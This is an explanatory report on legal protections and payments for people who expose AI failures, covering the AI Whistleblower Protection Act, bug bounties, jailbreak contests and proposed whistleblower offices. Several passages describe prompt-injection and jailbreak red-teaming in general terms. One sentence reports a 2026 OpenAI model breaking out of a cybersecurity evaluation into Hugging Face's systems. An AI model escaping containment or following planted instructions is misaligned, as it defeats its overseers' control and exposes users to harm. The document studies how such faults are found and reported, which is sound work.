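The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would protect people nationwide who warn of dangers that break no law, but it would not provide awards. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced it on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect people who report a security lapse that could let somebody steal an advanced AI system, or an "AI violation". An AI violation is either a breach of federal law connected with AI or a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. Luskin explains in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that whistleblowers would have to act in good faith but would not have to prove that anyone broke the law.

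The employee with the insulin results would be in a much better position under this bill. She has measured how often the chatbot gives the advice, and doctors can explain what happens to people who follow it, so the danger is specific. If her managers had read the results and done nothing, she could take the findings to a regulator, the Justice Department or a member of Congress.

In 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sayidali and colleagues find it unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who foresaw this and warned the government. Federal employees have long had protection for reports of "substantial and specific" dangers, but most private employees have not. Sayidali and colleagues name New York as the only state that protects private employees who report such dangers,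 but LawAI shows that Illinois also protects those who do so in good faith.

#### What an employee could recover

An employee who believed her company had retaliated against her would first complain to the Department of Labor. If the department did not reach a final decision within 180 days, she could sue in federal court and ask for a jury. If she won, she would get her job back with her seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs. No contract could take these rights away or force her into private arbitration.

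An employee who earned $200,000 a year and was out of work for three years would receive $1.2 million before interest, twice the $600,000 she lost. The payment depends on the retaliation and not on the value of her information, even though the extra $600,000 resembles a reward. An employee whose warning saved lives would get nothing if her company did not retaliate against her.

An employee who waited a year to act on retaliation might be unable to sue under the bill, even though the deadline for the lawsuit itself was still years away. Legal 500 describes a six-year period for bringing a claim, and Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, read the text as allowing six years from the retaliation or three from its discovery, whichever is later, up to ten years. But those limits apply to the lawsuit, which an employee can bring only after filing a complaint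 with the Department of Labor. For that complaint, the bill uses the procedure of an aviation safety law, which gives employees 90 days, and it does not clearly set a longer period.

#### Gaps in the bill

The bill's supporters worry most about the phrase "failure to appropriately respond." Gitau and colleagues point out that a whistleblower would have to show both that a danger existed and that the company had handled it badly. The bill does not define an appropriate response, so a company could cite almost anything it had done, such as adding a warning to the chatbot's answers, and argue that the employee had no protection. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to delete the phrase so that reporting a danger is enough for protection. This seems right, because an employee who knows the test results well may know very little about what executives decided to do with them.

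LawAI explains that federal law already lets people give trade secrets to the government in confidence, but only to report a suspected violation of law. The new bill protects only "lawful" acts. If an employee sent a regulator her company's secret test results to warn of a danger that broke no law, the company could argue that she had disclosed a trade secret unlawfully and lost her protection. A court might well reject this argument, but Congress could prevent it by extending the trade secrets exception to reports of dangers.

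Many people who test AI models do not work for the developer, and the bill would protect only some of them. It covers employees and independent contractors, and defines an employer as somebody who pays them. A tester at an outside evaluation company would be protected against retaliation by her own employer, but probably not by the developer, which could cut off her company's access to its models. Unpaid academics and volunteers would have no protection. Gitau and colleagues propose covering everyone who receives access to a non-public system under a written agreement. That would help invited testers, but not a researcher who independently finds a jailbreak on the public version.

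The bill does not clearly say whether employees can recover lost equity, the issue Kokotajlo's case raised. If the employee who lost $600,000 in salary also lost $2 million in shares, double back pay would leave her $1.4 million short before interest. A court might add the shares as compensation, or it might decide that their value was too speculative, especially if the company was private. Sayidali and colleagues suggest adding one sentence that would make taking back equity an act of retaliation.

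The bill would also make a silencing agreement unenforceable against a whistleblower, but it would not punish the company for asking staff to sign one. Sayidali and colleagues cite a March 2026 Government Accountability Office report, which found that sweeping agreements discourage reporting even when they are unenforceable, because employees do not know they are unenforceable. They would copy the SEC's Rule 21F-17. Gitau and colleagues, who include the same three authors, would also let the government fine a company up to 1% of its worldwide revenue for each act of retaliation, or up to $50 million for a developer with revenue of $5 billion. The government would keep the money.

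Retaliation is hard to prove even under generous rules. Sayidali and colleagues report that OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. The company said her departure was unrelated to those concerns and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell who is right. Under the bill, she would need to show only that her warnings contributed to the dismissal. Gitau and colleagues propose going further by presuming retaliation whenever a company punishes someone within 90 days of a report, unless the company proves otherwise.

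The limits on where people can report are partly deliberate. A warning to a journalist or campaign group would not qualify. Bullock and Arnold consider this sensible, because a broader law might let disgruntled staff hand valuable secrets to competitors. LawAI adds that publishing details of a dangerous capability could help criminals reproduce it. Gitau and colleagues would allow public disclosure when other channels have failed or the danger is serious and imminent, as the EU does. Without such an exception, employees have no protected way to warn the people at risk if a regulator ignores their report.

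#### Where the bill stands

The bill went to the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions. Twenty-two groups, including the National Whistleblower Center, wrote to the committee in support, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. A companion bill in the House also has sponsors from both parties. In mid-2025, Bullock and Arnold thought the proposal was as likely to pass as any AI measure they had seen, and noted that industry had hardly opposed it.

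The Act had still not passed eighteen months after its introduction. In June 2026, Grassley and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always enacts. Legal 500 reports that Grassley also tried to pass the Act by unanimous consent in late September, a shortcut that any senator can block, and that it was still pending on 5 November.

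Congress had not settled the final defence bill by 1 December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The public argument over the bill concerned exports of AI chips to China, and it was unclear whether the whistleblower amendment would survive. If the protections do not become law before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, Grassley and his allies will have to reintroduce them in the next Congress. Democrats will then control both chambers, which will change who runs the committees but need not hurt a bill with sponsors from both parties.

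Another route to federal protection is the Great American AI Act, a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on 4 June 2026. It would turn leading state rules on audits, transparency and retaliation into national standards, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). If its whistleblower provisions follow SB 53, employees nationwide would gain protection for reporting catastrophic risks, but the employee with the insulin results would still have none.

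The draft would also bar states for three years from regulating how developers build AI models. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) explains that the draft was split into separate bills so that each could go to the right committee. The safety rules for the most powerful models went into the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July. Trahan's office said this would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control. None of the bills had reached the House floor by mid-September.

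Trahan has since been rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may proceed without Obernolte, according to press reports that Lau and colleagues summarise. Her new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. This could matter a lot to whistleblowers, because a state could then protect people who report smaller dangers than Congress is willing to cover.

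## What bug bounties pay for finding faults in AI systems

None of these laws, in force or proposed, would pay anyone for discovering the chatbot's advice about insulin, but the developer could already choose to. Netscape offered outsiders money for finding faults in its web browser in 1995, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft now do the same for their AI products. A bug bounty doesn't depend on a false statement, a sanction or a fall in a share price. But it covers only the faults a company chooses to pay for, and few of those are failures of the model itself.

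### From report to payment

An AI agent is a model that acts for its user in other programs. Suppose a researcher finds that text planted on a web page can make a company's agent forward the user's emails to a stranger. She first checks the scope, the company's published list of the products and faults it will pay for. She may test only on her own accounts and must stop once she has proved the fault. Under a promise known as safe harbour, the company will not sue her if she follows the rules.

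A researcher who finds a fault sends her report through a platform such as Bugcrowd or HackerOne, which handles submissions for many companies. The company's staff then try to reproduce the fault. If they can't, or if someone else reported it first, she usually earns nothing. Anthropic pays a single bounty for several faults that share an underlying cause.

Next, the company rates the severity, which largely determines the payment. OpenAI starts from Bugcrowd's standard ratings but can change them at its "sole discretion". Under its security rules as of November 2025, OpenAI also decides when the researcher may publish, and aims to give permission within 90 days of the report.

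The company sets the program's scope, judges the evidence, decides the reward and chooses the publication date, so the researcher controls little beyond the quality of her report. A platform may mediate if she objects, but the company is the platform's customer.

### What the four companies will buy

All four companies pay for reports of ordinary security bugs, which are flaws in the software around a model, such as one that lets a stranger read a user's chats. OpenAI and Anthropic also pay for a few kinds of jailbreak, in private programmes. Companies pay only in narrow circumstances for reports of harmful behaviour that occurs when nobody is attacking the model, as with the insulin advice.

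The table covers the main programmes for AI products. Google's terms date from its programme's launch in October 2025. The other terms are from 2026, except OpenAI's publication rules.

| Programme | What qualifies | Maximum | Who may take part | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI security | Security bugs | $172,000 with bonuses | Public | With OpenAI's permission |
| OpenAI safety | Harmful actions by agents, some leaks and account abuse | $7,500 | Public | With OpenAI's permission |
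| OpenAI biology | Universal jailbreaks | $50,000 | Accepted applicants | Non-disclosure agreement |
| Anthropic model safety | Universal jailbreaks on biology | $35,000 | Accepted applicants | Only with Anthropic's consent |
| Google AI | Harmful actions, data leaks, model theft | $30,000 with bonuses | Public | After time for a fix |
| Microsoft Copilot | Security bugs | $30,000, exceptionally more | Public | Coordinated with Microsoft |

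Anthropic also has a public security bounty. The company asks researchers to wait for its written confirmation before they publish, though it says it supports their right to publish and will never stop them from reporting similar faults to other companies. The bounty excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), which Anthropic asks people to report by email instead.

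#### Jailbreaks

Both private programmes look for a universal jailbreak, a technique that works across a wide range of questions. Under Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), accepted participants receive a set of harmful questions about biology and free access to a test version of the latest model. Anthropic pays up to $35,000, depending on how detailed and accurate the model's answers are.

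OpenAI's programme works in much the same way. In July 2026, OpenAI raised the reward from $25,000 to $50,000 and made the programme permanent (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI may pay smaller amounts for partial successes.

The limits make some sense. A jailbreak that produces rude jokes does little harm, and a company that paid for every one would receive thousands of reports. But neither programme pays for finding a reliable way to make a model help with bank fraud.

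#### Harmful behaviour

Until 2026 OpenAI's bug bounty excluded nearly all problems with the content of its models' responses. OpenAI wrote in the rules that model safety issues "do not fit well within a bug bounty program" because they are not separate bugs that engineers can fix directly.

OpenAI (2026) partly reversed this in March by launching a safety bounty. The bounty pays when planted text hijacks an agent into doing harm or leaking private data, if the attack works at least half the time. It also pays for some other harmful actions by agents if the researcher can show "plausible and material harm". It still excludes ordinary jailbreaks. OpenAI will consider other faults case by case if they lead directly to user harm and the researcher can point to a specific remedy.

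SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that the launch terms of Google's programme exclude planted instructions, jailbreaks and "alignment issues", meaning behaviour that departs from what the developer intended. The programme's most valuable category is an AI system taking a harmful action, which planted instructions can cause. Google won't pay merely because a model followed instructions planted by a stranger, but it may pay if the model then took a harmful action, such as unlocking somebody's front door.

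Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* most closely resembles a conventional security bounty. It pays the most for flaws that let an attacker run code on Microsoft's systems. It pays at most $8,000 for manipulating the model's reasoning, and normally nothing for an attack that affects only the attacker. People can report harmful content under the label "AI derived harm", but such reports do not typically earn a bounty.

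An outsider who documented the insulin advice would therefore have little chance of being paid. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft would accept the report without paying for it. OpenAI might pay up to $7,500 if the researcher could also suggest a specific fix. An employee of the developer would have even less chance, since companies generally bar their own staff from their bounties.

### Maximum and typical payments

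In November 2026 OpenAI raised its security rewards. Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026) reports that the base payment can now reach $30,000 for critical flaws in its main products and $100,000 for exceptional ones. Bonuses multiply the base. In the largest example, Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* lists a factor of 1.30 for a recently launched feature, 1.15 for a high-quality report, and a loyalty bonus for the programme's most established researchers. The total of $171,925 implies that the loyalty bonus is also 15%. Without it, the same report would earn $149,500.

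Nobody has been shown to have earned $172,000 for finding a flaw in ChatGPT. Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT* stresses that OpenAI gave the figure as an illustration. In another of OpenAI's illustrations, the reward for a flaw that lets an attacker take over a ChatGPT account with one click rises from $6,500 to $51,577, slightly more than the company offers for a universal jailbreak on biological weapons.

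Typical payments have been much smaller. When the programme began in April 2023, Fortune (2023) found an average of $1,287.50 over the first 14 faults, with most payments between $200 and $300. Quinn's *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty* reports that OpenAI had rewarded 417 security reports by the spring of 2026, and that the average payment over the latest three months was $590.95. Punto Informatico reports that the firm Parameter Labs received only $5,000 for a flaw that exposed private chats. The new rates should raise these averages, but it is too early to say by how much.

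The safety bounty had paid even less. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, counted six rewarded reports since the programme opened. The average payout over the latest three months was $250, the minimum. Even if all six reports had earned the maximum, the total would have been $45,000.

According to the essay, the most likely reason for the small number of payments is that OpenAI's systems are already fairly robust, but few people may know about the programme, or OpenAI may interpret its rules narrowly to save money. The significance of six payments also depends on whether OpenAI received ten reports or ten thousand. OpenAI does not explain which reports it rejects and why, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is correct.

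Google had paid more than $430,000 in rewards for finding faults in its AI products by October 2025, about two years after it began offering them. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* reports that Google managers admitted the scope of the rewards had not always been clear.

Microsoft's programmes are far bigger, though most of the money is unrelated to AI. Windows Central's *Microsoft pays security researchers $20M following AI-backed surge in bug reports* puts the latest annual total at a record $20 million for 562 researchers, up from $17 million for 344. The average per researcher fell from about $49,000 to $36,000. Some people evidently make a decent living from bounties, but mainly by finding security bugs.

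### Prize competitions

A bounty usually stays open and pays for each fault that qualifies, while a prize competition has a deadline and a fixed pool of money for which entrants compete. A competition suits a company that wants many people to test one model quickly, and it limits how much the company pays.

In August 2025 OpenAI offered $500,000 for faults in gpt-oss-20b, a model whose weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) it had just released for anyone to download. The contest ran for about three weeks on Kaggle, a website for data science competitions. OpenAI asked for faults that its standing bounties mostly did not cover, including deception, sabotage and reward hacking, where a model finds a way to score well without doing the task. Judges considered how severe, widespread, new and reproducible each fault was.

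Every judge can run the same copy of an open model, so a company cannot quietly change the model between the report and the test. However, OpenAI cannot recall copies people have already downloaded, so publishing a dangerous fault exposes every user who keeps the old version.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person to get answers to all ten test questions with a single universal jailbreak, and $10,000 to the first team to do so with several jailbreaks. Someone who found a different, equally serious jailbreak a day later had no claim to the main prize, even though OpenAI would need to fix both. The present programme drops the requirement to be first.

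#### What the contests found

Anthropic has published unusually detailed results for its Constitutional Classifiers, separate models that screen what users ask and what Claude answers. In a 2024 test, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to find a universal jailbreak, for a reward of up to $15,000. None succeeded, but that version of the system also refused many harmless questions.

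In February 2025 Anthropic opened an improved version to the public for a week. Of 339 participants, four passed all eight levels of the challenge, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid $55,000 in all, and nearly all the participants earned nothing. Together they spent an estimated 3,700 hours on the contest, so the average pay was about $15 an hour.

The two rounds also show why a failed search proves little. A company that had stopped after 2024 could truthfully have said that 183 people had found no universal jailbreak. The 2025 result shows how quickly a larger group can find one, although the versions differed, so it does not prove that the first testers missed a flaw.

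Gray Swan, a US company that tests AI security, ran a much larger contest with the UK government's AI Security Institute in March and April 2025. Several AI developers sponsored the $171,800 prize pool. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) reports that nearly 2,000 people tried 1.8 million times to get 22 AI agents to break their rules, for example by revealing private data or making forbidden payments. More than 60,000 attempts succeeded, and every agent failed at least some of the tests.

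The prizes came to less than $3 for each successful attack, which is cheap for this kind of evidence. Many of the attacks were variations on one another, so the number of distinct faults was much smaller. The researchers turned the best attacks into a standard test for other models, and kept them private so that criminals could not copy them. A single report to one company rarely leads to a test that can be used on other models.

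Another contest paid for evidence of something closer to a false claim. At the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024, 495 people tested OLMo, an open model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. Participants could earn cash by showing that the model's documentation needed to change, according to *To Err is AI* (McGregor et al., 2024). A report could qualify because the model behaved worse than its documentation led users to expect, even if no single answer was shocking.

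The OLMo rule comes closer than the standing bounties to rewarding reports of AI failures in general, but researchers have little to disprove if a developer promises very little.

### Bounties for bias

In 2021 Twitter used a bug bounty to look for social harms. Its software cropped large photographs automatically, and users had complained that it tended to keep white faces in the preview and cut out black ones. Twitter studied the complaint, confirmed some bias and began abandoning automatic cropping. It then released the code and offered prizes totalling $7,000 to people who found further harms.

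Bogdan Kulynych, a graduate student in Switzerland, won the $3,500 first prize. He altered computer-generated faces and found that the software preferred those that looked younger, slimmer and lighter-skinned. Other entrants found that it tended to cut out people with grey hair and favoured Latin script over Arabic.

The contest lasted about a week, and Twitter never turned it into a permanent bounty. After Elon Musk bought the company in 2022, he dismissed most of the team that had organised it. Rumman Chowdhury, who had led the team, later co-founded Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that has run more bias bounties and helped organise a public test of eight language models at DEF CON in 2023. Bias bounties have continued mainly as occasional contests with small prizes. None of the programmes in the table lists bias as a fault it pays for.

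The Algorithmic Justice League, a US group that campaigns against harmful uses of AI, examined the use of bounties to find algorithmic harms in *Bug Bounties for Algorithmic Harms?* (2022). Josh Kenway and his co-authors drew on the history of security bounties and interviews with people who knew the field well. They thought bounties could help to uncover these harms, but only with changes to who takes part and what happens to the findings. People who suffer from a biased system are often not professional hackers, and a company can use a private bounty to control what the public learns.

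Bias can also be harder to prove than a security bug. A hacker can prove a security bug with one demonstration on her own account. Bias is a difference between groups, so proving it may take thousands of cases and data that only the company holds. Kulynych could do it with little effort because Twitter had released the code.

### Why AI faults fit badly

#### Outputs that vary

Most bounty rules are written for faults that recur when someone repeats the steps. A language model's output is often partly random, so the same question can produce a safe answer nine times and a dangerous one the tenth.

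The dangerous insulin advice appeared in 20 of 1,000 test conversations, or 2%. If the developer's staff repeated the question ten times, they would have only an 18% chance of seeing it, and they would need about 149 attempts for a 95% chance. The staff might well close the report as impossible to reproduce, although about 20,000 people would receive the advice if a million asked the question.

OpenAI avoids this work by requiring attacks that hijack agents to succeed at least 50% of the time, which excludes rare faults. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* argues that this threshold is far too high, since a criminal may need to succeed only once. It also quotes programme rules that accept less reliable attacks if they have a high impact and the researcher shows they are not a fluke, so the threshold may be less strict in practice.

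Any fixed threshold also creates borderline disputes. If staff test an attack 20 times and require ten successes, an attack that works 40% of the time will pass in about a quarter of such trials. A fairer rule would multiply how often a fault occurs by how much harm it does, but someone would have to estimate the harm.

#### Faults shared by several companies

Developers train their models on similar data with similar methods, so one jailbreak may work on several models. Zou and colleagues found that attacks often transferred from one agent to another. Many companies also build products on another company's model. Microsoft tells researchers to report faults in OpenAI's models to OpenAI, even if they found the faults through Copilot.

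A researcher who finds a flaw that affects five companies may have to file five reports under five sets of rules, and the first company may forbid her to tell the other four. Participants in Anthropic's jailbreak programme need permission to disclose a jailbreak outside the programme, even after it has been resolved. Anthropic's security programme, by contrast, lets participants warn other companies about similar flaws.

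Shayne Longpre and more than 30 co-authors proposed a remedy in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). Researchers would report each flaw on a standard form, with details such as the system's version, how to reproduce the flaw, and its likely severity and frequency. Developers would accept reports of a much wider range of flaws and give good-faith researchers legal protection. A coordinating centre would pass each report to every company the flaw might affect.

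The proposal deals well with duplicate reports and legal threats. It is less helpful on payment, because a centre that sends a report to five companies still has to settle which of them pays the researcher. If each expects another to pay, the researcher may not be paid at all. Companies might also hesitate to share a report that would help a competitor more than it helped them.

#### Disputes over severity and repair

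Security experts broadly agree that a flaw letting a stranger run code on a server is serious, but they don't agree on how serious it is when a chatbot flatters a depressed user or gives half of a dangerous recipe. How useful the half recipe is depends on what the reader already knows and can find elsewhere, which is why OpenAI excludes jailbreaks that reveal only easily found information. A company also has an interest in deciding that the missing half was the important one, because that makes the flaw seem less serious.

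Faults in a model can be harder to repair than security bugs. An engineer can often fix a security bug by changing a few lines of code and then check that the attack no longer works. Training a model to refuse one version of a dangerous request may leave other versions working or make the model refuse harmless questions. An earlier version of Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* made the related point that risks of abuse are often inherent to a product's features and that switching off the feature may be the wrong response.

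Companies can refuse to pay for faults they know about but can't yet fix. Microsoft normally excludes types of vulnerability for which it is working on a broad solution. Anthropic warned in May 2026 that it would probably treat reports of one type of flaw in Claude Code, its programming tool, as duplicates while it redesigned the affected feature. This is reasonable if the redesign arrives soon, but if it takes years, the company won't be paying people during that time to show how serious the problem still is.

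### The flood of reports written by AI

AI has made bug bounty reports easier to write but not easier to check, the same problem the SEC has with its tips. The clearest case is curl, a free program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. Clubic reports that the project ended its bounty in January 2026 after a surge of unreliable reports, many of them generated with AI. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, wrote in his blog post *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) that he wanted to remove the incentive to send in poorly researched reports, whether or not AI had written them. The share of reports that described a real vulnerability fell from above 15% in earlier years to below 5% in 2025.

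Before that, the bounty had been very good value for software on that scale. Since 2019 it had paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, or about $1,150 each.

The burden was the time spent sorting reports. Stenberg wrote in 2025 that three or four members of the security team looked at each report, for half an hour to three hours. If 5% of reports are real and each report takes 3.5 people an hour, the team spends 70 hours for every real flaw it finds. At $50 an hour, that would cost $3,500, about three times the average bounty. Curl also depends heavily on volunteers.

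Larger companies have changed the rules of their bounties instead of ending them. GitHub, a Microsoft-owned site where programmers store code, split its bounty into a public scheme and a private one (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). Anthropic closes unproven reports from AI tools and requires a working demonstration. Microsoft pays a tenth of the normal reward for an incomplete report on Copilot, so a flaw normally worth $30,000 earns $3,000.

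OpenAI's bonuses for clear demonstrations and long service should discourage people who send hundreds of guesses, but they also favour established hackers over, say, a doctor who has never filed a report and notices one dangerous answer.

Some AI-assisted reports identify real flaws. Microsoft made record payments to 562 people during a surge in such reports, and it would not have paid them for flaws that did not exist. But good and bad reports now look alike until somebody tests them. Reports of harmful model behaviour may be even harder to assess, because a reviewer cannot simply run the code and see whether it breaks.

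### Compared with SEC and False Claims Act awards

The largest SEC award since 2023 was $279 million, about 1,600 times OpenAI's illustrative maximum. The relator in the eClinicalWorks case received about $30 million, roughly 175 times that maximum. The award for the smallest qualifying SEC case is normally about $300,000 if the SEC collects in full, more than any AI bounty in the table.

Most informants receive nothing, and many lose their jobs. A bounty hunter can make dozens of attempts a year and mostly risks her time, so a skilled hacker might reasonably prefer bounties.

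The gap still matters because developers cap AI bounties in advance, whereas whistleblower awards are a percentage of the sanction or recovery. A jailbreak that could help someone cause $10 billion in damage would still earn its finder $35,000 or $50,000.

The maximum bounties also don't reflect what it would cost to hire the same people. At $150 an hour, $50,000 buys about 333 hours of an expert's time. A researcher who thinks she has a one-in-ten chance of finding a universal jailbreak should therefore stop after about 33 hours if she cares only about the money. Reputation, curiosity and concern for safety clearly motivate many testers too.

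### A reward whose terms the company writes

Of the four conditions for a reward, a bounty has a reliable source of money and evidence that is often easy to check. But the company under scrutiny controls the other two, the trigger and the claimant's right to collect. It can narrow the programme's scope after embarrassing reports, classify a serious fault as moderate, or close the programme. A court will usually enforce the bounty's contract, but the contract gives the company wide discretion.

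A company has some reason to pay generously for bug reports, because researchers who feel cheated may publish their findings or sell them to someone else. This pressure is strongest for security bugs, which criminals and governments also buy. Few people would pay for proof that a chatbot gives bad advice about insulin, so its developer loses little by offering no reward.

Secrecy is the more serious objection. A non-disclosure agreement protects the public while a dangerous jailbreak still works, but it is much harder to justify after the company has fixed the fault, when researchers could learn from it and customers could judge how often the safeguards fail. Under Anthropic's and OpenAI's private programmes, the public learns about findings mainly when the company chooses to publish them. Anthropic published informative results in 2025, but it could have withheld them.

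SEC Rule 21F-17 limits these non-disclosure agreements too, but only for reports to the SEC about possible securities violations. It does not protect a tester who warns another developer about a danger that involves no legal violation.

Still, bounties have some advantages over other rewards for exposing faults. The tester does not have to show a court or regulator that anyone broke a law or suffered harm. She can report a dangerous fault privately, whereas MedSec's arrangement with a short seller depended on alarming the public before St. Jude could repair its devices. The process can also be quick. Anthropic promises to acknowledge a security report within three business days, while Kim Gwang-ho waited five years for his award for exposing defects in Hyundai's engines.

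These advantages are greatest when the company wants to know about a fault and can fix it. They shrink when a fix would delay a profitable product. The company may even prefer not to receive a report, because injured users could cite it in court as evidence that the company knew of the danger. If the managers of the employee in the earlier example read the insulin results and did nothing, she faced that kind of company, and no bounty would have paid her to tell anyone else.

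## Proposed rewards for exposing AI failures

A public authority could pay the employee who documented the chatbot's insulin advice if the chatbot's maker will not. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) proposes an office that would take tips from across the AI industry, investigate them and give informants a share of the resulting sanctions. The paper's evidence comes from older scandals in other industries.

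### What moved 30 whistleblowers

Ethan Beri of the University of Oxford and Mauricio Baker of RAND, a US research organisation, drew 30 cases at random from two lists of notable whistleblowers. The lists came from Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a US group that supports whistleblowers. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries. Beri typically spent an hour and a half to three hours on a case, using interviews and press reports to record what motivated the whistleblower and what happened afterwards.

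At least 26 of the 30 (87%) had a moral motive. Ten had a grudge, and eight (27%) had a financial motive. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation, the range reflecting cases where the sources were unclear. Four received death threats. Speaking up harmed the careers of at least 43% and helped those of at least 17%.

The 27% figure may understate the importance of money, because only four of the 30 reported through a legal procedure that could have paid them. Harry Markopolos, who warned the SEC about Madoff, is the only one who may have acted purely for money.

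Beri and Baker acknowledge that the sample includes only whistleblowers who eventually succeeded. It therefore cannot be used to estimate how likely a tip is to succeed or to determine what would have persuaded silent colleagues to speak. Beri and Baker tried to compensate by tracing each person's earlier failed attempts and noting what the sources said about colleagues who did nothing.

The cases are also famous. Only 13% of the whistleblowers sought anonymity, and the true share is probably higher, because someone who stays anonymous rarely becomes famous. Fame could distort the figure for moral motives too, since whistleblowers and the reporters who interview them both prefer a story about acting on principle. Beri and Baker compared several accounts of each case to guard against this, and their result agrees with the study of drug-company relators by Kesselheim and colleagues. But 30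 cases is a small sample. Even if they had been drawn at random from all whistleblowers, eight out of 30 would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 12% to 46%.

Drawing partly on other research, Beri and Baker recommend paying informants 10% to 30% of the sanction, as the SEC does, or a larger share, because AI employees may give up very lucrative careers. Informants could report anonymously, get advice if they were distressed or unsure whether anyone had broken a rule, and in some cases get a US visa meant for people who help investigators. The office would need plenty of staff to sort the tips. Beri and Baker also suggest expanding the scheme gradually, because companies might use a very generous one as an excuse to resist audits.

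Like the existing programmes, this office could share a sanction only if somebody had broken a rule. Sayidali and colleagues point out that many of the most serious risks from advanced AI are not yet illegal. The office would not pay the employee with the insulin results until a law covered that kind of advice.

### What an AI employee stands to lose

Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that the equity he risked by refusing to sign OpenAI's exit agreement was at least 85% of his family's net worth. Even admitting that the agreement existed would have violated it, according to the journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog. OpenAI backed down, so the case is stronger evidence that employees risk large losses than that they suffer them.

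Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that Jacob Coxon gave up equity when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after four months there and two months before his shares would have vested. He still has shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. Coxon warned that AI could end humanity, but he also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He was therefore not reporting a violation, so a reward set as a share of a sanction would have paid him nothing.

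Employees who keep their shares can still lose money if a damaging disclosure lowers the price. Ho, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2026) that equity he could not yet sell was "this huge proportion of my net worth". An employee who holds $10 million of a developer's shares would lose $1 million if their disclosure lowered the share price by 10%, even if the company never retaliated.

#### The break-even sanction

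An experienced researcher could plausibly lose $5 million in equity and pay. The *Wall Street Journal* put OpenAI's average stock-based pay in 2025 at about $1.5 million per employee, so $5 million is a little over three years' worth.

This employee breaks even when the expected gain, p × s × F − C, is zero. With a 5% chance of success and a 30% share, that requires a sanction of about $333 million ($5 million divided by 0.015). The table varies one assumption at a time.

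| Employee's loss | Chance of success | Share | Break-even sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 5% | 30% | $333 million |
| $5 million | 5% | 10% | $1 billion |
| $5 million | 20% | 30% | $83 million |
| $1 million | 5% | 30% | $67 million |

California's SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation. Even if the state gave informants 30% of the penalty, a 5% chance of receiving that share would be worth at most $15,000 per violation.

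European fines could be large enough if informants received a share of them. The EU's maximum fine, 3% of worldwide turnover, reaches $333 million for a developer with a turnover of about $11 billion. At a turnover of €20 billion, the same chance of receiving the same share of the maximum fine would be worth €9 million. But regulators rarely start with the maximum, and a fine a tenth as large would reduce the informant's expected reward to €900,000.

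An employee willing to lose $2 million to do the right thing needs a reward that covers only the remaining $3 million. This lowers the break-even sanction to $200 million, which is still far more than most companies ever pay.

Reducing a whistleblower's financial loss may be cheaper than raising the reward. AIWI's *AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026) would explicitly include equity in the remedies under the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that would protect employees but pay no awards. If a court restored $4 million of the $5 million in lost equity, the break-even sanction would fall to $67 million. Someone who resigned in protest, as Coxon did, would still lose the shares, because the bill compensates people only for retaliation.

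### The bill to pay informants on chip smuggling

Congress has come close to creating an AI-related reward programme, but it would reward reports of chip smuggling rather than AI failures. The Stop Stealing our Chips Act, sponsored by Senators Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, would pay people who report violations of US restrictions on exporting the most advanced AI chips to China. *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026), from Warner's office, says the programme is modelled on the SEC's and cites reports of at least eight Chinese smuggling networks that have each handled deals worth more than $100 million.

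The amended text, which congress.wiki (2026) reproduces from the Senate record, would let the Commerce Department pay an informant between 10% and 30% of the fine it collects. It sets no minimum fine. Nearly any individual could qualify, including foreigners and outsiders who work out the violation through their own analysis. The bill excludes people on certain US sanctions and export blacklists, as well as federal employees doing their jobs. For compliance staff and auditors, it largely copies the SEC's 120-day rule.

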